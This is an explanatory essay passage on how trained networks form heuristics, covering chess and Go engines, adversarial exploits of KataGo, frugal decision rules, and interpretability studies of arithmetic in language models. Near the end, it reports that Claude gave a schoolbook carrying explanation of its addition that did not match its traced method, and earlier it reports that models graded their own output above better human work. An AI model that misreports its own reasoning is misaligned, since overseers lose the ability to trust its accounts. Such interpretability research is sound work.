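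The network plays "without search" in the sense that it doesn't play out moves explicitly, but it might do something like looking ahead inside its layers. Deeper networks played better, up to about 16 layers. We would expect this if they were looking ahead, though there are other possible reasons.

The network also had trouble finishing won games, though it was evidently good at finding winning positions. Once several moves were almost certain to win, its estimates for them were practically the same and gave it little help in choosing between them. It could start one winning plan, switch to another, and end up with a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from search in positions that were already won.

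Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. People and programs mostly play in separate pools there, which makes the two ratings hard to compare, and people often resign lost positions that programs play on. But a chess master who looked at its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. Stockfish, which it learned from, solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles, and it isn't clear whether a larger network would match that.

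*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. In one position, the network chooses to push a pawn to trap a white rook, which can't retreat because White's own pawn stands behind it. When the position has no such pawn, the network no longer tries to trap the rook. This comparison shows that the network's choice depends on the fact that makes the move good, which a good move alone wouldn't show. A strong human player would also give up the plan for that reason.

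The same network also recognised a fortress, a position in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defence. It found the only move that draws and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people can learn from a network whose chess judgement goes beyond ours. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn from examples of it, and if it fitted the activity produced by AlphaZero's games better than that produced by human games. They then turned the patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800.

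Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the improvements ranged from one to five more correct answers. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

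The individual puzzles are more informative than the scores. In one, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero would first attack with the bishop from g5, tempting Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn, and only then retreat to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved.

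Grandmasters know that it can be useful to provoke a weakness, but AlphaZero built an unusual plan on this idea, breaking the normal rule against giving up a queen for less valuable pieces. The grandmaster had missed the plan, but called it "clever" when he saw the analysis. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have stronger expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

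This is some evidence that the network's heuristics overlap with ours, since experts could understand them and probably learn some of them. But Schut and colleagues filtered out ideas that were hard to teach to another network, so we can't learn much from the study about whether AlphaZero also has heuristics that people couldn't learn.

### A blind spot in Go

The strongest evidence that learned heuristics differ from ours comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones, and capture an opponent's connected group by filling every empty point next to it. They therefore need to judge which groups are safe. KataGo, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does, normally judges this far better than any person.

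Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. Unlike in ordinary self-play, where both sides learn, KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the adversary learned only how to exploit KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

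The adversary is a bad Go player, and loses even to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from records of the adversary's games, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage.

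KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and a more thorough repair, in which KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds.

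| Version of KataGo | Adversary's method | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, May 2023 | Varied ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange | 512 | 91% |
| More practice, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |

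Training the last adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the version it defeated. Tseng and colleagues also suspected that the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, which processes every small patch of the board in the same way. They trained a Go program with a transformer instead, but ring attacks beat that too. They now think self-play is the most likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn what its opponent hasn't learned either.

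The rings differ in size and in what lies inside them, but people see them as variations on one trick, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against it. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training but failed on slightly different ones, so its sense of which groups are safe doesn't seem to include a general idea of a ring. That sense is probably a large collection of learned impressions that work very well on positions like those in its practice games.

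KataGo's heuristic extends to new cases differently from a person's, since KataGo fails on positions that amateurs can read correctly, even after training on many similar ones. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because no human player has ever faced an opponent that practised against a frozen copy of them, and perhaps such an opponent would find human blind spots too. KataGo's weights also don't change between games, so it can't learn from a defeat as a person can. This explains why the adversary can keep winning with the same trick, but not why KataGo still fails after training on similar positions.

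This is one kind of position in one game, and Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, the example shows that a system's superhuman average performance is poor evidence that its judgement is sound everywhere.

### Judging a line of reasoning

A language model working on a hard problem needs to estimate whether its current line of reasoning is making progress, much as AlphaZero estimates the value of a position. In November 2025, Patel interviewed Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads the AI company SSI, about why models seemed to lack such an estimate (*Ilya Sutskever*).

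Sutskever explained that a value function, which makes such estimates, could give a model feedback before it earns a reward for its final answer. If the model spends a thousand steps on an approach and then concludes that it is hopeless, training could immediately make the model less likely to try that approach. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing likewise knows at once that something went wrong.

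Patel objected that a half-finished chain of reasoning may be hard to evaluate. In programming, for example, people often have a wrong idea, then go back and change something. Sutskever expected deep learning to be able to evaluate such chains, and thought engineers would use value functions in future if they weren't already. He added that a model could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly.

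Sutskever thought people's value function was "very, very robust", with a few exceptions such as addiction. A teenager learning to drive can tell right away how badly it's going, and is ready after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever suggested that emotions are part of the value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

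Sutskever acknowledged that evolution may explain much of our ability to see and move, which would give the young driver a head start. He therefore put more weight on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn these reliably from little data, he argued, they may have a better way of learning. Models may know far more mathematics than the average person, but in his view they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

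Sutskever illustrated this with two imagined students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first. The comparison is suggestive, but it assumes that the second student's advantage comes from a better way of learning and not from what he had already learned.

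KataGo's misplaced confidence fits Sutskever's view that machine judgement is fragile. But people can be confidently wrong too, like the physician who spread typhoid while apparently predicting it. Sutskever also said that there was probably a way to build systems that learn as people do, and that he had ideas about how but wouldn't discuss them publicly.

### Training judgement directly

Some engineers now train language models to make quick judgements without writing out their reasoning. They call these "System One" models, after Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes one with about seven billion trainable weights. A user supplies a situation, a question and the possible answers, and the model gives a probability for each answer. A short request takes about 36 milliseconds.

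The model first learns from questions with known answers, then learns to treat differently worded versions of the same content alike. In the last stage, a program tries each available action in a simulated environment and records how often it leads to each outcome, and the model learns to predict those frequencies. AlphaZero learns to estimate the value of a position in a similar way, because its training target also comes from what happened afterwards.

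The last stage uses a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the actual success rates, so the model can't reduce its average loss by being overconfident. Suppose an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time. With the logarithmic loss that language models use in pretraining, a prediction of 70 per cent has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for 50 per cent and 0.76 for 90 per cent.

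Learning from outcomes raised the model's accuracy on a fixed set of simulated tasks from 50.6 to 64.8 per cent. On a broader test of 23,900 decisions, the final model was right 78 per cent of the time and ranked fourth of 61 systems. So gradient training can improve fast judgement outside board games, although the model was still wrong more than a third of the time on the simulated tasks.

The middle stage raised accuracy on reworded questions from 75.7 to 85.9 per cent, which suggests that the model's earlier judgements had depended partly on wording. Kahneman and Tversky showed that people's judgements can also depend on wording, but a reliable sense of which ideas are promising shouldn't change much when someone describes the same idea differently.

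This method needs an environment where a program can try every action and see what happens. That is feasible for choosing the next step on a web page. But testing a research idea might take months, and a failure might be due to poor execution rather than the idea itself.

### Judgement in research work

Research is closer to what Gowers had in mind, because it involves deciding what is worth pursuing and when a result is good enough. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do regularly. In the first attempt, in February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger collection of tasks that included planning research projects and graphic design. The best two models averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's marking scheme.

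In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

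The models' weaknesses on research tasks were largely failures of judgement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Gowers thought that models succeed in mathematics partly by making many attempts. They may have stopped at their first attempt on research tasks because they didn't detect that the plan wasn't good enough. A failed proof usually has an error that the model can find, but a mediocre research plan has no single step that is plainly wrong.

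The tasks come from one organisation, and people get attached to their first ideas too. But Epoch judged the models by the standard it expects its staff to meet, not by that of an ideal researcher.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. One way to give a model feedback on open-ended work is to have another model grade it. Patel mentioned in his interview with Sutskever that developers were already trying this as a kind of value function. If the grader prefers work that resembles its own, training will reward that resemblance along with quality, and may strengthen the judgements that needed correcting.

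## Rules of thumb that work by ignoring information

AlphaZero's network takes the whole board as input when it evaluates a position. People often base decisions on much less information, and Gigerenzer's school thinks this can make them more accurate. The school's frugal heuristics are precise enough to program, so we can check whether trained networks learn to use them.

### Take-the-best and tallying

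Suppose you have to say which of two cities is larger, and you know only a few yes-or-no facts about each. Psychologists call these facts cues. A cue is useful only when one city has it and the other doesn't, and its validity is how often it then points to the right answer:

validity = correct inferences / possible inferences

If exactly one city in each of 100 pairs has a top-league football team, and that city is the larger one in 90 of the pairs, then having a team is a cue to size with a validity of 0.9.

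Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, define the take-the-best heuristic by three rules:

1. **Search:** go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. **Stopping:** stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. **Decision:** choose the city that has it.

If no cue separates the cities, you guess. Tallying instead ignores the validities. You count the cues in favour of each city and choose the city with more.

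The two heuristics can disagree, as they do for these imaginary cities:

| Cue | Validity | Ashby | Borton |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.0 | no | no |
| Top-league football team | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Intercity rail station | 0.7 | no | yes |
| University | 0.6 | no | yes |

Neither city is a capital, so take-the-best moves on to the football team and chooses Ashby without checking the station or the university. Tallying chooses Borton by two cues to one.

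If the cues are independent, we can multiply their odds to see which answer is better. The football team gives odds of 9 to 1 for Ashby. The station gives 7 to 3 for Borton and the university 6 to 4, which together make 3.5 to 1. Ashby therefore has about a 72 per cent chance of being larger, so take-the-best gives the better answer. If the football team's validity were only 0.75, Borton would be slightly more likely to be larger, at 54 per cent, but take-the-best would still choose Ashby. Take-the-best loses no accuracy when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Tallying suits cues that are about equally good.

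### Bias and variance

Ignoring some cues can improve your predictions only if you don't know exactly how much weight each cue deserves. In practice you don't, and you have to estimate the weights from examples. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe 20 tasks that compared the heuristics with linear regression, which calculates the weights that best fit the known examples. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Averaged over the 20 tasks, regression fitted the known data best, but both heuristics were more accurate on new data. Take-the-best was the most accurate of the three, although it looked up only 2.4 cues on average, while the others used 7.7.

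Statisticians explain such results by splitting a rule's error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the rule's average estimate over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the estimates change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that no rule can remove.

Suppose a cue's true weight is 1.2. Tallying always gives it a weight of 1, so the squared error in the weight is 0.2² = 0.04, all of it from bias. An estimate from *n* examples might be right on average but have a variance of 1/*n*. With ten examples, its expected squared error is 0.1, which is worse than tallying. The estimate does better than tallying only with more than 25 examples, and with 100 its expected squared error falls to 0.01.

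In one of the 20 datasets in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018), the task is to say which of two houses sold for more. Take-the-best beat regression when both had learned from 20 comparisons, but lost to it when both had learned from 100.

### Frugal rules as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues also showed that the heuristics and regression are opposite ends of one scale. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights **w** that minimise

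‖**y** − *X***w**‖² + θ‖**w**‖²

Here *X* holds the cues for each training comparison and **y** holds the outcomes. The first term is the squared error on the examples, and the second penalises large weights, like the last term of AlphaZero's loss. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior, an assumption about the weights that the learner makes before seeing any data. Here the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. If its variance is η² and the noise in the outcomes has variance σ², then the strength of the penalty is θ = σ²/η². A narrower curve is a stronger prior and gives a larger penalty.

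To get tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the learner already knows each cue's direction, for instance that a football team is never a sign of a smaller city. This removes the negative half of the bell curve. As η approaches zero, the prior becomes so strong that the data hardly affect the weights, and each one approaches the average of the half-curve that remains:

average weight ≈ η√(2/π) ≈ 0.8η

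So the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. Because the choice depends only on which city has the higher total, tiny equal weights give the same winner as weights of 1. The learner is now tallying, regardless of the cues' validities in the data.

Take-the-best needs a different prior, which suppresses information about how cues overlap. If cities with a football team usually have a rail station too, the second cue partly repeats the first, and regression adjusts for this. As the prior strengthens, the adjustment disappears, and each cue's weight eventually depends only on its own validity *v*, and equals 2*v* − 1. In the city example, the football team, station and university get weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Parpart and colleagues then add a rule that decides by the strongest available cue alone. That rule doesn't follow from the prior, so their derivation explains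 tallying better than it explains take-the-best.

Across the whole range of tallying priors, an intermediate strength did best on every one of the 20 datasets. The cue with a weight of 1.2 illustrates why. With ten examples, the best compromise between the fixed weight and the estimate has an expected squared error of 0.029, which is lower than that of either alone. With 100 examples, the compromise's expected error is 0.008. Ordinary regression beat tallying once both were given the cues' directions, which means that much of regression's poor performance had come from getting the directions wrong.

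Parpart and colleagues conclude that frugal heuristics work because they roughly match the structure of the world, and that discarding information is never optimal. This assumes that the learner has a suitable prior. By contrast, a theorem in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) shows that when a reasoner is unsure how precise the cues are, it is optimal to stop after a limited number of them if the reasoner's prior gives enough weight to extreme values of that precision. Under stronger conditions, the reasoner makes the same choices as take-the-best.

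### A network that learns frugal rules

None of this explains how a learner would come to use a frugal heuristic without being programmed to. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained a network by gradient descent on many small decision problems. In each problem, the network made ten choices between two options, each described by four numerical features, and was told after each choice which option was better. The importance of each feature stayed the same within a problem but changed between problems. The network's weights were fixed after training, so it could adapt to a new problem only by carrying information forward from one choice to the next.

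Binz and colleagues limited the network's complexity through the loss:

loss = prediction error + β × description length

The description length is roughly the number of bits needed to store the network. If β is zero, complexity is not penalized. As β increases, training keeps only the connections that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for storing them.

Researchers trained separate networks for three situations, then gave students the same kinds of problem. The students predicted which of two aliens would win a sporting contest from a few numbers, without being told what the numbers meant.

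| What the learner knows | What the limited network learned to do | Students it described best |
|---|---|---|
| The features' order of importance | Decide on the most important feature alone | 23 of 28 |
| That higher values are always better | Add the features with equal weights | 24 of 24 |
| Neither | Give each feature its own weight | 22 of 27 |

In the first two rows, the last column counts students whose choices best fitted the simple heuristic itself. The students in the third group saw only two features because only 14 of 23 students did better than chance in a version with four.

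The network without a limit leaned towards the heuristics only in its first few choices, when it had little data, and then began to weight the features separately. Experience of the right kind of problem was therefore not enough to keep it using the heuristics; it also needed a limit on complexity. Students who best matched more strictly limited networks also tended to answer faster, as we would expect if they were using simpler procedures.

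The groups were small, and Binz and colleagues chose the value of β that best fitted the students' choices. The single-feature rule is also simpler than take-the-best. Two numbers are almost never exactly equal, so the first feature almost always decides without a search through the others.

Other evidence on whether people use frugal heuristics is mixed. Binz and colleagues' review finds that people use them more when information takes time or money to get, or effort to remember. In one experiment, take-the-best described 72 per cent of participants under a heavy memory load and 56 per cent of those without one. Without such demands, most studies find that people combine several cues, so a network that weighs everything is sometimes like a person.

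Training on realistic problems may be another way, besides limiting complexity, to give a network human-like tendencies. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 10,000 realistic problems in which one quantity predicts another, such as calories and weight. About three quarters of the relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. Like people, a network trained on these problems learned rising lines more easily than falling ones and guessed too low beyond the range of its examples. Jagadish and colleagues argue that adaptation to realistic problems explains much of human learning and decision-making. However, the language model had learned from human writing, so the problems it wrote may have passed some human expectations on to the network.

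### A summing rule in monkeys

Animals' heuristics may also depend on how their brains learn. In one experiment, monkeys had to tell apart two stimuli, one of which evoked stronger activity in the relevant brain cells. The best method would have been to weight each cell by how informative it was. The monkeys apparently just added up the activity, and took a high total as a sign of the stimulus that evoked more of it.

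In 2026, neuroscientists trained a model network on this task in two ways. With gradient descent, the network learned the optimal weighting. With Oja's rule, a simple model of how connections between brain cells change, it learned to sum as the monkeys did. Oja's rule is

change in weight = learning rate × output × (input − output × weight)

Unlike the error-correcting rules described earlier, this rule doesn't use the right answer. It strengthens connections from cells that are active when the output is high, and the subtracted term keeps the weights from growing forever. The weights come to match the strongest pattern in the activity, whether or not that pattern is the most useful one.

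Suppose one stimulus evokes activity of 6 and 4 in two cells, and another evokes 2 and 4. Only the first cell distinguishes the stimuli, so it is best to read that cell alone. Oja's rule settles on weights of about 0.75 and 0.66, which is close to a plain sum. This works well enough, since the totals are 10 and 6. But if the stimuli evoke 6 and 2, and 2 and 6, both totals are 8 and summing fails. In the model, the network then gradually subtracted each cell's average activity, and Oja's rule found a solution that worked. In the two-cell example, it would learn to compare the cells.

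This is a model of one task, and other learning rules might produce the same behaviour in monkeys. It also doesn't show that gradient descent can't produce a summing heuristic, since Binz and colleagues' network learned one that way. The results differ because gradient descent on prediction error alone didn't favour a sum when a better method was available, while Binz and colleagues' loss penalised the better method.

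### Whether a large network has any reason to be frugal

We can turn these results into an argument about ordinary large networks:

1. Gradient training produces frugal heuristics when complexity is expensive or data are scarce.
2. A large network has billions of weights and a huge amount of training data.
3. So it has little reason to become frugal.
4. Engineers could give it one by adding a cost to its training.

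If this is right, the difference from people comes from the conditions of training, not from gradient descent itself. The difference may not be a defect, because according to Parpart and colleagues, a learner with plenty of relevant data should use all of its cues.

The argument's weak point is that mental shortcuts can save several different resources. Binz and colleagues penalize the storage a procedure needs, but people also save time and attention. Engineers already penalize long reasoning, which limits time. A network trained under one of these penalties may not develop the habits that another would produce. For example, a limit on storage might teach a network to consider fewer features of a proof without teaching it to abandon a bad approach sooner.

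### Google Flu Trends

In a well-known example from Gigerenzer's school, a simple rule beat Google Flu Trends, a large model that used web searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries. In the model's first test, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, but it then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160, and the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the model down in 2015.

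*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a recency rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. With the official figures as first published, before later revisions, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

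The rule could adapt to a new outbreak within a week, whereas Google's model had learned that flu comes in winter. People may also search for flu because it is in the news rather than because they are ill. Searches would then be a shortcut that failed when people's behaviour changed.

The rule won partly because it used an excellent cue, last week's official figure, while Google's model relied on searches. A regression that used the same official figure, with two weights that the researchers updated every week, did about as well as the rule overall and slightly better on the first published figures, with an error of 0.24. An equally frugal rule that used the figure from a year earlier had an error of 0.73. The choice of cue therefore mattered more than having only one. Google's model was a linear combination of search variables, so we can learn little about today's networks from its failure.

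Ben Taieb and Taylor made the case for machine learning in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. They suggested that models trained on many datasets at once might beat simple rules even when conditions change quickly. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing. A pretrained language model is in a similar position. What it has learned from other subjects could act as a prior when it has only a few examples of a new one, so it might cope with scarce data without ignoring cues.

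### How language models weigh cues

Recent evidence suggests that language models give attributes different weights rather than simply tallying them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares methods of predicting models' choices between options with several attributes. The most successful method gave each attribute its own weight, estimated from the model's earlier choices. On new choices, a rule with equal weights was 11 per cent less accurate, and a rule that counted the attributes on which each option was better was 17 per cent less accurate.

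These results fit the argument that large networks gain little from using less information. But neither of the simple rules was take-the-best, so a model might still sometimes decide using a single attribute. Asking the model is an unreliable way to find out, because the attribute it named as decisive was the most influential one in the fitted method only 61 per cent of the time.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models made nearly optimal decisions through processes fundamentally different from people's. This also fits the argument, but it doesn't show whether a limit on complexity would remove the difference. To test that, researchers could train two language models that are identical except that one has a penalty on complexity, and give both the alien contest. If the argument is right, only the model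 with the penalty should keep relying on one feature when given the order of importance, and switch to equal weights when given only the directions.

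## The small rules found inside trained networks

A language model's choices can suggest how it weighs cues, but they don't show how it computes its answers. To find that out, interpretability researchers look inside the network. They have studied arithmetic especially closely. It makes a good test case because we know the right answers and schools teach a procedure for finding them. Column addition, in which you add the digits from right to left and carry when a column reaches ten, works for numbers of any length. Has a language model learned something like it, or has it just memorized sums from its training text?

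Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, rather than with a general algorithm or memorized answers. They found this in all four models they examined, which had between 6 and 70 billion weights. Their most detailed results are for Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta.

### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

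Llama3-8B processes text in 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and then thousands of neurons transform the information at each token. The model receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226" is one symbol rather than three digits.

To find the parts that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues swapped activations between problems. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. Then they ran the first problem again, but replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity from the second problem. If the part matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They measured this with

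effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P* is the probability after it. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A part that plays no role has an effect of zero.

Only a few attention heads mattered. Each copied one of the numbers, or the minus sign, to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Neurons in the middle and later layers then computed the result there. Nikankin and colleagues tested this circuit by replacing the activity of every component outside it with that component's average over many problems. The circuit alone accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score given to the right answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer,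 were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is most active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to results that leave a certain remainder, or to a first number that is even. Suppose that three rules apply to 226 − 68, and that each adds one point to the numbers it favours. The first rule in this table is real and the other two are made up:

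| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 154 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

None of the rules identifies 158 alone, but together they do.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Their standard was fairly loose, since a neuron matched a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covers. As a stronger test, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The model still answered most of the affected problems correctly because other rules supported the same answer.

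### How the rules develop and where they fail

To see when the rules appear, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on heuristic neurons. More of the heuristic neurons found in the final model appeared as training went on. At each point, the neurons that were also in the final model accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution. They found no sign that the model had started with a different method and later replaced it.

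The rules sometimes produce wrong answers. On the problems Llama3-8B got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer less support than on those it got right. For example, a neuron might respond to most problems whose first number is even, but not when that number is 226. A shortage of matching rules doesn't explain the errors, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons.

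Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the rules aren't tied to one way of writing a problem. In three Llama models, a shared group of neurons handled arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and in computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity already carried information about the right answer, so the result is better evidence of how the model uses these neurons than of why it failed. The model evidently uses them in much the same way in all three formats.

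### Adding by turning circles

A few months after Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a more unified method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with a newer version of Llama, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

On a clock with ten hours instead of twelve, the number 36 falls on 6 and 59 falls on 9. Turning the hand nine hours past 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. A clock with a hundred hours would give 95 itself, but its positions are so close together that a slightly inaccurate hand could point to 94 or 96. A clock with two hours, one for even numbers and one for odd, rules out both because the sum is odd.

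The models represent numbers in much this way. The position of a number *a* on a circle with period *T* is

(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

and Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. There is also a straight line along which numbers increase in size, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles on each circle.

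Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserting the right number's position on the helix. This raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as inserting the model's own activity for that number did. The helix described the model's activity less well in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. They also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, though they suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. They say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

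### Two paths in Claude

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced addition in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute trained to approximate them. The results therefore partly describe the substitute, although the researchers also tested them by intervening in the original model.

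Claude used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Claude also used the memorised fact in surprising places, so the rule wasn't just a memory of particular sums. Part of the network that responds to a 6 and a 9 was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and Claude correctly predicted 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 6-and-9 part with that of a part that responds to two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

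The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed nothing like it. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while it learned to add by being trained to produce the right number, and nothing in that training forces its explanation to match its method.

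### How the accounts fit together

These three descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a small rule, but it also marks a position on the circle with period 10 and does the same job as Claude's last-digit path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama that track the ones digit and the tens digit, as parts of Claude do, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same kinds of neurons.

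The best evidence on how such neurons work together comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 into February, although it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places around that instead. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14.

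Feucht and colleagues traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. The same neurons were used for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. For 6 + 8, the groups with periods 5 and 10 both compute a remainder of 4.

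This suggests that "bag" is a misleading word for the model's method of addition, because the rules are organised. Each neuron follows a small rule, groups of neurons carry out definite calculations, and the groups together determine the answer. However, Feucht and colleagues studied one model and mostly one layer, and had to amplify the circles' activity tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem. The case for an organised method is also weaker for multiplication and division than for addition.

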